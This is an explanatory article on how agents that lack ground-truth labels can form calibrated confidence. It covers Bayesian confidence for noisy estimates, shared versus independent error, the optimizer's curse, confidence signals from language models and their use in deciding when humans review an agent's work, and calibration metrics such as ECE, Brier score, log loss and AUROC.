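# Calibrated confidence for agents that cannot see the right answers

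## What does confidence mean when the agent never learns the right answer?

An agent's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. An agent is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Statisticians and weather forecasters have long used both ideas, and researchers now apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Checking calibration requires a record of which answers were right, but many agents, human and artificial, have to act without one.

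Suppose an agent lifts two parcels, one in each hand, and has to say which is heavier. The left one feels like 4.2 kg and the right one like 3.9 kg. These figures are internal estimates, which the agent computes itself, and each equals the true weight plus some error. The true weights are the ground truth. The choice "left" is correct if the left parcel really is heavier, so the choice is either right or wrong even though the estimates are numbers. The agent's confidence in that choice is the probability that the left parcel is heavier, given that the two felt like 4.2 and 3.9 kg.

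Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, define confidence this way for human decisions, and they note that judging one's own decisions matters most when outside feedback is absent or sporadic. In their definition, the agent computes the probability from its internal states and a model of how those states arise, including how noisy they are. An agent that underestimates its own noise can therefore calculate correctly and still be overconfident.

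### Calibration is not accuracy

Written out, the condition for calibration is

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every value of p that the agent uses. The vertical bar means "among the cases where". Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of work on language models that carry out tasks over many steps, give the same condition and attach a warning to it: confidence can satisfy it and carry no information.

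Being calibrated is different from knowing a lot. The *Calibration* wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, compares two people. Person A picks between two options, is right 60% of the time and is 60% confident every time. Person B is right 90% of the time and 99% confident. B knows more, but only A is calibrated, because A's confidence matches how often A is right.

Now take an agent that solves 35 of 100 tasks and gives a confidence of 35% on each of them. It meets the condition exactly, and nobody can use its confidence to find the 35 solved tasks, because it gives the solved and the unsolved ones the same number. What it lacks is discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. (Even this useless sort of calibration takes some knowledge. The agent has to know its own success rate, and that figure normally comes from labels,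 which are records of the ground truth for individual cases, possibly with errors.)

Something close to this happens with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three kinds of confidence on 842 test questions, of which the models had answered 28% correctly. After recalibration, the confidence that the models stated in words had the smallest average gap from actual accuracy, but it was the worst of the three at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It stayed near the overall success rate, and in nine of the ten groups of questions it never rose above 50%.

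Calibration is also a property of a set of cases, not of a single answer, so it can change when the set changes. If an agent reports 70% confidence in every answer, and gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, it is calibrated on an even mix of the two. On the hard questions alone, the same agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration on cases that someone could check is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about cases that nobody could check.

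### Four ways the truth can be missing

Sometimes the right answer only becomes available later. A forecast of the sea level in 2050 can be scored reliably in 2050, but every decision that depends on it comes earlier, and the agent that made it may no longer be in use by then. Agents built from language models face the same delay on a scale of minutes or hours. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent gives a confidence at every step of a task, and the label for all those steps is whether the task eventually succeeds.

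In other cases, finding the right answer costs money. A specialist could review each of a model's medical answers, but a hospital will pay for only some of the reviews. The model can then be checked on a sample, with uncertainty that depends on the sample's size. Ghosh and colleagues checked their own automatic graders this way. People inspected 200 graded outputs from 15,000 model-question pairs and agreed with the grader on 195. All five disagreements were mathematics answers that the grader had marked wrong because of their formatting. The human review thus showed that cheap automatic labels can err in a consistent direction.

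In other cases, the agent doesn't have the right answer but an evaluator does. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate the probability of success on 100 software-repair tasks. The models making the estimates could read the code but not run anything, so they could not see the test results that the researchers had. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the average prediction for finished repairs was 77% and the success rate was 22%. In such a set-up, the evaluator can fully check calibration even if the agent never learns the result. Most measurements of language models have this form because they use questions with an answer key. They show what an agent does when it cannot see the key, and it is a further inference that the agent does the same when no key exists.

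Finally, a question may have no single right answer. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a town should spend its spare money on a library or a park, and on many views of value judgements, neither side is mistaken. If so, the left-hand side of the calibration formula is undefined, and waiting longer or spending more won't change that. We could instead ask which option a majority of residents would choose after a week of discussion. That question has an answer, so an agent can be calibrated about it, but this wouldn't make the agent calibrated about what the town should do.

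A milder problem is easy to confuse with this one. Several actions may be good at a given step of a task, so it makes little sense to ask whether the chosen action was *the* correct one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* deals with this by asking only about eventual success, which has a definite answer. Confidence can then be checked once that answer is known.

### Independent noise and shared error

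When no check is at hand, what can an agent find out about its own errors? That depends on which part of the error one means. Any internal estimate breaks down as

$$\text{estimate} = \text{true value} + \text{shared error} + \text{independent noise}.$$

The error in an estimate combines independent noise, which is different each time the agent makes the estimate, with shared error, which stays the same. Suppose the person with the parcels lifts them again, and the left one now feels like 4.0 kg and the right one like 4.1. The change is independent noise. But bulky objects tend to feel lighter than compact ones of the same weight, so if the right parcel is the bulky one, its bulk will make it feel lighter on every lift. Averaging a hundred lifts cuts the typical noise to a tenth but doesn't reduce the effect of the bulk, so the person becomes much more confident and may still be just as wrong.

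Measurement science has long had names for these parts. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. The reference for systematic error is a true value, or a standard good enough to serve as one. The reference for random error is the average of an infinite number of repeats. An agent can approach that average by repeating the task, so it can measure its independent noise without labels. Most of the difficulty of label-free calibration comes from the shared error, which repetition cannot measure.

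Shared error is error that repeated attempts at the same case have in common. It may push the estimate up in one case and down in the next, so it need not look like a steady bias across cases. Whether an error is shared or noise depends on what changes between attempts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that part of a model's apparent confidence on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options. If every attempt shows the options in the same order, a bias toward option B is shared error. Shuffling the options before each attempt turns the same bias into noise, which repetition reveals.

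Much the same is true of answers that are not numbers, with the most frequent answer taking the place of the average. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini solve each of 500 mathematics problems nine times and took a vote. On 28.4% of the problems, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one. On 6.6% of the problems, the model found the right answer at least once but a wrong answer won the vote. Li and Long prove that when the model's most probable answer is wrong, the chance that the right one wins shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows.

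### The raw signals of a language model

A person can report how sure they feel, but a language model's confidence can be estimated in several ways. Lin and colleagues compare these by the model access and computation each requires.

| Signal | How one gets it | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probability the model computed for the words of its answer | Output probabilities | Almost none |
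| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage, or interpret phrases like "I think" | Text only | Little |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Ask the same question several times and count matches | Text only | One full answer per repeat |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activity | Internal states | Little, once trained |

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" directly measures how strongly the model favours B. Free text is harder because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split its probability. A common workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*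 (2026) includes this method in its comparison.

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but it depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats a percentage and a verbal hedge as two separate signals, which seems wise given Ghosh and colleagues' results. They asked the same models for a number from 0 to 100 and for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was 0.13, where 1 would mean identical ordering. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. In more than a quarter of those cases, the same model declined to answer when a wrong answer would have lost it points.

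Agreement between repeated answers estimates self-consistency, the probability that a new independent attempt gives the same answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses self-consistency as a stand-in when there are no labels, but states that it is not the probability of being correct. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Ding found that when at least 80% of gpt-4.1's fifty attempts agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

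A probe checks a model's internal states for signs of confidence that don't appear in its text. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared methods that read internal states with methods that use only outputs, across nine combinations of model and environment. In each combination, the best predictor of success was a method that reads internal states. But training a probe to predict correctness requires labels, which is a problem for an agent without the right answers. Ghosh and colleagues avoided the need for labels by training their probe to predict whether the model's repeated answers would disagree. Like repeated sampling itself, such a probe misses errors that the repeated answers share.

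None of these readings is by itself a probability of being correct. To convert one into that probability, we need either labels, which show how often answers with a given reading are right, or an assumption about the agent's errors.

### Why oversight depends on it

People cannot inspect everything an automated system does, so they need a way to choose what to check. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, proposed using the system's own confidence. Low confidence that it was performing well would trigger more human oversight, and a powerful system with low confidence that its decisions fit human interests would shut down or act cautiously. This was one of twenty-nine proposed research directions, and Critch and Krueger thought perfect calibration might be impossible in practice. Kaddour and colleagues describe a present-day version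 for software, which is to accept repairs with high estimated success and send the rest to human reviewers. With estimates like the ones they measured, most of the failed repairs would be accepted without human review.

How well calibrated the agent must be depends on the rule for calling a human. If reviewers have time for ten cases a day and take the ten with the lowest confidence, only the ordering matters. If the rule is "call a human below 90%", the number itself has to be right. The agent that gives 35% to everything is calibrated but doesn't help under either rule, because the first would pick cases at random and the second would send every case to a human. Shared error is most harmful here because it produces confident wrong answers, which never reach a human.

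Even an accurate probability of error is not enough to decide when a human should step in. Lin and colleagues compare an agent that opens the wrong file with one that emails the wrong person. The two mistakes may be equally likely, but only the first is easy to undo.

Critch and Krueger illustrate the problem of trust with two investment salesmen. Bob tells Alice she has a 99% chance of doubling her money, but she can look up his record, and only 65% of the investments he gave a chance above 95% have doubled. Charlie also says 99%, but he has no record. Alice asks how he arrived at the figure, learns that he has done almost no market research, and does not believe him. Someone overseeing an agent that has no labels is in the same position as Alice with Charlie, and has to judge the agent's confidence by how the agent arrived at it.

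## How can an agent turn its own noisy estimates into a confidence?

A person comparing two parcels by hand has only an estimate of each one's weight. To turn those estimates into a probability that one parcel is heavier, they also need to know roughly how much parcels usually differ in weight and how far off their own estimates tend to be. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given evidence, then gives the confidence. The calculation is short if every quantity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is the usual starting assumption.

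### One comparison, step by step

Let d be the true difference in weight, left minus right. Before lifting anything, the agent expects differences to centre on zero with variance τ², which statisticians write as d ~ N(0, τ²). This is the agent's prior. After lifting, the agent has an estimate of the difference,

$$x = d + \text{error},$$

where the error also centres on zero and has variance s². Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so τ and s are the typical sizes of a difference and of an error.

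Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimate. The result is another bell curve, which describes what the agent should believe about d once it has x:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,x, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2 s^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

The fraction in front of x is below 1, so the agent should believe the difference is smaller than it estimated. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

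If x is positive, the agent chooses the left parcel, and its confidence is the part of this bell curve that lies above zero. That depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from zero. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

$$\text{confidence} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau\,|x|}{s\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The bars around x make the formula work for a choice of either parcel.

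If τ = 2 kg, s = 1 kg and the felt difference is x = 1 kg, the mean is 0.8 kg, the variance is 0.8 kg², and the confidence is Φ(0.89), or about 0.81. If asked for the difference instead of a winner, the agent could give a range with a 95% chance of containing it, here −0.95 to 2.55 kg.

In this example, misjudging the noise changes the agent's confidence a lot. An agent that thinks its errors are half their real size reports a confidence of 0.97, and one that thinks they are twice their real size reports 0.64. The prior matters less unless it is very narrow. The confidence is 0.67 with τ = 0.5 kg and 0.84 with an unlimited τ. Whatever values the agent assumes, its confidence still rises with the felt difference. So if all its cases are equally noisy, an agent with the wrong τ or s still ranks them in the right order, which preserves its discrimination but not its calibration.

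If an agent uses the right values, its confidence is calibrated, and the proof is almost trivial. In *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016) consider all the situations in which an agent computes the same confidence, say 0.81. In each of them the probability of being correct is 0.81 by definition, so the share of correct choices across all of them is also 0.81. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions or any theory of how the agent perceives or chooses. It does assume that the agent's probabilities are the true ones, and an agent without labels has no obvious way to make sure of that.

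### Why a hundred repeats can mislead

Now suppose the error has two parts, a shared error with variance 1 and independent noise with variance 1. For one lift of each parcel, s² = 2, and a felt difference of 1 kg warrants a confidence of about 0.72.

The agent then lifts the pair 100 times, and the differences average 1 kg. Averaging n estimates divides the variance of the noise by n and leaves the shared error as it was:

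$$s^2 = 1 + \frac{1}{n}.$$

With n = 100, s² is 1.01, which justifies a confidence of about 0.81. An agent that treats all its error as noise would instead use s² = 0.01, and its confidence would be within 10⁻¹⁸ of 1.

| Number of estimates averaging 1 kg | Confidence if the agent ignores shared error | Confidence warranted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
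| 100 | almost 1.00 | 0.81 |

The right-hand column never gets past 0.81, however long the agent continues. (With this much shared error, 100 repeats are worth about as much as two estimates with entirely separate errors.)

The table assumes an average of exactly 1 kg. Over many pairs of parcels whose differences follow the prior, an agent that ignores its shared error would have an average confidence of 86% after one estimate per pair and be right 80% of the time. After 100 estimates per pair, its average confidence would be 99% and it would be right 85% of the time. The extra estimates would therefore raise its accuracy by 5 percentage points but its confidence by 13.

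The agent cannot detect shared error from its own data alone. It can measure its noise from the scatter among repeated lifts of the same pair, and it can measure how much the averages vary from one pair to the next. In the example, this second variance is the prior variance plus the shared-error variance, 4 + 1 = 5, plus a little leftover noise. But a prior variance of 5 with no shared error also gives 5, and so does a prior variance of 1 with a shared-error variance of 4. The three cases produce lifts with exactly the same statistics, yet an average of 1 kg warrants a confidence of almost 1.00 if there is no shared error, 0.81 if the shared-error variance is 1, and 0.59 if it is 4.

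The agent can't tell which case it is in by doing more lifting, so it has to get the size of the shared error from another source, such as weighing a few of the parcels on scales.

### The best of ten estimates is usually too high

When an agent chooses among many options by picking the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose ten options all have the same true value, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.54 on average, because it is the one with the highest noise.

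In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and studied it in decision analysis, where analysts rank projects by estimated value and choose the top one. Someone who takes the estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed, and Smith and Winkler suggest this may be one reason decision makers distrust such analyses. The excess grows slowly with the number of options, from about 0.85 standard deviations for three equal options to about two for thirty, a figure that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) also gives.

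Real differences between the options weaken the effect, because the choice then depends more on true value and less on noise. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the expected disappointment with three options falls from 0.85 when their true values are equal to 0.54 when neighbouring values are one standard deviation of noise apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. A simulation error in the original article had put the last two disappointments at 0.22 and 0.05, which understated how much of the effect remains when the options differ.

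The remedy is the shrinkage from the two-parcel case. If the true values of the options centre on μ with variance τ², the agent replaces each estimate y with

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y-\mu).$$

With ten options, μ = 0, τ = 1 and s = 1, the highest estimate averages 2.18, and the true value of the option behind it averages 1.09. The formula halves every estimate, so the value the agent expects from that option also averages 1.09. The correction works even though the agent picked the option after seeing the estimates, because each shrunk value is already the expected value given everything the agent has seen, and picking the highest adds no information. If the options are all equal, τ is zero and the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 on average. The formula then replaces every estimate with μ, which removes the whole excess.

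An agent that doesn't know μ and τ can estimate them from all the options together, which statisticians call a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler's article uses this method, as does an article the post's author co-wrote a year later. If the ten estimates have a variance of about 1, and the agent knows that noise alone would produce a variance of 1, then the options probably differ little in true value, and the agent should shrink its estimates heavily toward their mean.

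The correction is only as accurate as its inputs. If the agent in the last example believes that τ² is 4 when it is really 1, it shrinks each estimate by a fifth instead of a half and expects 1.74 from the winner, which is 0.65 too much. If it believes that τ² is 0.25, it expects 0.44, which is 0.65 too little. Underestimating the noise also makes the expectation too high, just as overestimating τ does, because the formula depends only on their ratio.

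Shrinkage changes how much the agent expects from each project, but it can change which project the agent picks only if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean μ = 0 and variance τ² = 1. An estimate of 3 with a noise variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while an estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 1 shrinks to 1.0, so the second project is the better choice. An agent that assumed a noise variance of 1 for both would pick the first.

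Shared error is a problem here too. Suppose the estimate of each of ten equal options has its own error, which stays the same every time the agent repeats the estimate. Even after a hundred estimates of each option, the winner would still look 1.54 better than it is. The ten averages would also be stable and clearly different, so the agent would take the differences as real and not shrink its estimates at all.

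### Do people and animals compute confidence this way?

Many of these models come from psychology and neuroscience, where researchers wanted to know what a feeling of confidence consists of. Animals can't state a percentage, so experimenters have to infer their confidence from what they do. In one experiment described in *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012), monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and earned a reward for looking towards whichever of two targets matched the direction of motion. On some trials they could instead look at a third target, which brought a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys took the certain reward more often when they were more likely to be wrong about the motion.

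Hangya and colleagues wanted predictions that an experimenter could test without seeing the agent's internal estimate. One is that as the task gets easier, average confidence should rise for correct choices and fall for wrong ones. The agent gets an easy comparison wrong only when the error in its estimate is large enough to reverse a big difference. Such an error is usually only just large enough, so the estimate lands near zero, where confidence is low.

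Another prediction concerns comparisons in which the options are exactly equal and the agent doesn't know it. Its choices can then be no better than chance, yet its average confidence should be 0.75. The reason is that noise alone produces the estimate. If the noise is symmetric and all true differences were equally likely beforehand, the confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and the middle of that range is 0.75. (In the parcel example, where large differences are rarer than small ones, the figure is 0.73.)

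An evaluator who looked only at these comparisons would call the agent overconfident by 25 percentage points, although it is perfectly calibrated over all the cases it meets. The mismatch appears because the evaluator sorted the cases by something the agent could not see. Such sorting could explain some of the "hard-easy effect", an old finding that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so Hangya and colleagues suggest treating it with caution.

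Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*, looked for these patterns in people's confidence reports and concluded that the feeling of confidence rests on a statistical computation. This gives the Bayesian account some support, but many other procedures would produce the same patterns. Hangya and colleagues themselves simulated a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, used one minus its p-value as the confidence, and found the same relations to difficulty and accuracy. Fleming and Daw show that three differently built models all produce rising confidence for correct choices and falling confidence for errors.

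In the simplest of those models, a single internal signal produces both the choice and the confidence, as in the parcel formula. Such an agent can never be less than 50% confident in a choice between two options, because evidence that pushed its confidence below 50% would have changed the choice. But people often notice their own mistakes a moment after making them. To allow for this, Fleming and Daw give the agent one signal for choosing and another for judging the choice. The errors in the two signals may be correlated. The agent then judges how likely its choice is to be right much as it would judge someone else's.

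Such an agent catches more of its own errors when its second signal is more precise. It catches fewer when the two signals are more correlated, even if both are as precise as before, because they then share more of their errors. If the two signals are identical, the agent catches none of its errors.

The model also implies that an agent can learn something from its own choice. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence is still about 0.7 when the second signal is exactly neutral, because the agent knows that its choices are usually good and treats this one as evidence. Its confidence ratings should therefore separate right from wrong answers better if it makes them after choosing than before. Fleming and Daw point to an experiment by other researchers in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. The ratings of people who decided first separated right from wrong answers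 better, though the difference in average confidence was not statistically significant.

### Confidence in a matter of taste

In all the experiments above, the experimenter knows the correct answer, but a choice between two snacks has none unless one counts what the chooser really prefers. Researchers have dealt with this by measuring the preference separately. Fleming and Daw cite studies, including one from 2013 by De Martino and colleagues, in which brain activity related to the evidence for a choice also tracked people's reported confidence.

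*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (2020) reports an experiment of the same kind. Thirty-one hungry participants first bid money for each snack, under auction rules that made it best to bid what the snack was worth to them. They then chose between pairs of snacks, picking the one they would rather eat in one condition and the one they would rather avoid in the other. After each choice, they said how confident they were that it was a good one. When the researchers split the choices at the median confidence, the high-confidence half followed the difference in bids more closely.

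So people can partly tell how reliable their choices are, even in matters of taste. But the experiment only measures whether a person's choices agree with their own bids, and both express the same preference. If attractive packaging raises both the bid for a snack and the chance of choosing it, the choice still counts as correct. That is reasonable if a snack's value is how much the person wants it at the time, because packaging then changes the right answer. But if its value is how much they will enjoy eating it, packaging distorts both the bid and the choice, and the researchers would need ratings taken after eating to detect the error.

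*An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* (2020) uses repeated ratings as a direct measure. People reported how certain they were of their ratings of many options, and the study also calculated how consistent the ratings were when people rated the same options again. This consistency measures only noise that is independent from one rating to the next.

### Evidence against the Bayesian account

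People's confidence depends on what is at stake, although it should not if confidence is the probability of being correct. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which the prospect of winning money raised confidence and the prospect of losing money lowered it, even when difficulty and performance were similar.

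People show a related bias when they learn by trial and error which options give the largest rewards. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that the difference between the two options' learned values and the value of the chosen option together best explain people's confidence. They therefore feel more confident choosing an option worth 9 over one worth 8 than choosing an option worth 2 over one worth 1, although in the Gaussian model both choices warrant equal confidence if the noise is equal.

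Perceptual decisions may have a similar bias. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) starts from the hypothesis that confidence depends mainly on the evidence for the chosen answer and little on the evidence against it. In the paper's simulated network of nerve cells, some cells respond to relative evidence and drive the choice, while others respond more to absolute evidence and drive the confidence. The network reproduced several findings in which confidence and accuracy do not change together.

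Fleming and Daw acknowledge that even the prediction about errors has exceptions. In some experiments with moving dots, people's certainty rose with the strength of the motion even when their answers were wrong. They also seemed to judge how hard a decision was partly by how long it had taken them, so they could feel confident about an error they had made quickly.

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that people compute correctly from wrong beliefs about their own noise. Fleming and Daw model general overconfidence this way, and it probably explains some of the findings. This reply also makes the account hard to refute, because some set of beliefs will nearly always fit. The effect of money is harder to explain by wrong beliefs about noise, because the size of a prize carries no information about how noisy one's eyesight is. The formula seems safest as a standard for what confidence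 should be, and as a rough description of what people do when only the evidence varies.

### Earlier confidence signals in artificial agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, wanted confidence signals well before language models were commonly used as agents. In *Introspective Agents*, Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016) proposed that an agent should predict facts about its own learning the same way it predicts facts about the world. Their three example signals were how often the agent has visited a situation, how large its prediction errors there tend to be, and how much the quantity it predicts varies.

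In their illustration, a robot on a grid of nine squares predicts the colour of the surrounding walls. It sees a wall's colour only when it moves into that wall. It spends most of its time in the upper left corner, so its visit counts there are high. But the upper wall keeps changing colour, and no number of visits makes that colour predictable. An agent that relied on visit counts alone would trust its prediction for the upper wall as much as its prediction for the left wall, whose colour stays the same. In terms of the Gaussian model, it would be treating all its error as if it averaged away.

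Prediction error does expose the changing wall, which is why Sherstan and colleagues wanted agents to use several signals together. However, an agent can compute this error only if it eventually observes the outcome, as the robot does when it moves into the wall. Both variance and prediction error can also miss a consistent mistake. A robot with a tinted camera could see the left wall as the same wrong colour every time. Its variance would be low, and so would its prediction error, because the robot checks its predictions with the same camera.

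A later approach trains several copies of a model and measures how much they disagree. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, did this for a simulated car crossing a road with traffic. They trained ten neural networks with different random starting points and partly different samples of experience. Each network estimated the value of every available action, such as giving way or following a particular car. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. In familiar traffic, this ratio averaged 0.04 for the chosen action and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so they set a limit of 0.2. If every action exceeded the limit, the car gave way and could brake harder than usual.

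With this rule, which needs no labels after training, the car had no collisions in the kinds of traffic it had trained on and avoided most collisions in unfamiliar traffic. The remaining collisions fit the method's main weakness, which is that all ten networks can agree and be wrong. Because they learned from the same simulator with the same rewards, any error in how it modeled drivers would reach every network, and their spread would not show it. The ratio also isn't a probability. A limit of 0.2 separates familiar from unfamiliar situations but doesn't specify how often the chosen action is right.

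An agent can also calculate a confidence from a model of its own body before it has tried anything. In *Confidence-Aware Decision-Making and Control for Tool Selection*, Anil Meera and Lanillos (2024) had a simulated robot choose between mechanical arms. They define the robot's confidence as the precision (inverse variance) of the control command it settles on, and derive it from the equations of the arm and the robot's priors. Among 300 randomly generated arms, the arms in which the robot had higher confidence did better on average at reaching a position and at reaching a speed. When the task was to reach a set acceleration, the robot had the same confidence in every arm, and the arms performed about equally well. High-confidence arms also performed better under a constant outside force that the equations left out.

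These results come from simulations in which the robot had the right equations for each arm. If it had the wrong mass for an arm, the formula would return the confidence for an arm of that mass instead of the real one. The formula doesn't include the arm's position or the command, so the robot can compute its confidence in advance. But that confidence stays the same throughout the task, even while the arm is missing its target.

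## Which measures show whether confidence is calibrated?

The confidences described so far all rest on assumptions about error that may be wrong. An evaluator with labels can test these confidences directly by comparing them with how often the agent is right. The measures used for this comparison also matter for agents without labels, because label-free methods try to reproduce or bound one of them.

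Suppose an agent answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and three of those are right.

### Four scores for the same ten answers

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

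$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where bin b holds n_b of the n answers. In the example, the gap is 0.1 for the answers at 0.9 and zero for those at 0.6, so the ECE is 0.05. The agent's confidence is off by 5 percentage points on average. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so the ECE is the same whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

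A reliability diagram also shows whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes it as a bar plot with one bar per bin, whose height is the share of answers that were right. A calibrated agent's bars end on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. A bar that ends below the diagonal means overconfidence, as it does here, where the bar at 0.9 has a height of 0.8. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of answers. Equal widths work badly for an agent that nearly always reports a confidence of 0.9 or more, because most of the bins are almost empty.

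The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

For the ten answers it is 0.205. As Lin and colleagues note, Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. If all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the split is exact:

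$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{accuracy}_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

where ȳ is the overall success rate, here 0.7. Reliability is 0.005, which is the calibration error again, but squared. Resolution is 0.01, and it is larger when the agent's confidence levels correspond to very different success rates. Uncertainty is 0.21 and depends only on the success rate. So 0.005 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205.

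Log loss also scores each answer separately, but uses logarithms:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

Log loss is 0.609 here. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the agent's confidence in its wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the Brier score only to 0.222, but log loss to 0.839. If its confidence in that answer were 1, log loss would be infinite.

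AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 of them and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 13/21, or about 0.62. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

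The scores are easier to interpret next to those of two other agents that gave the same ten answers with different confidences.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.609 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |

Lowering 0.9 to 0.8 removes the calibration error and leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. Saying 0.7 every time also gives an ECE of zero, as with the agent that said 35% about every task. But it gives the worst Brier score and log loss of the three, because it has no resolution.

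Both scores are proper, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, saying 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.16 and saying 0.9 gives 0.17. But neither score measures calibration alone. An agent that says 0.5 about the toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but still has a Brier score of 0.25. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that one can't tell from a high squared loss whether the outcomes are really random or only too complex for the predictor.

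The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between sets of answers. An agent that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.0475, far better than any agent in the table, though its AUROC is 0.5.

### How ECE jumps

An agent that reports 0.5 confidence in every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of 0. If its confidence moves to 0.49 on the answers it gets right and 0.51 on the ones it gets wrong, its ECE rises to 0.51, because accuracy is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so confidence differs from accuracy by 0.51 in both.

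| Measure | 0.5 for every answer | 0.49 if right, 0.51 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.51 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0 |

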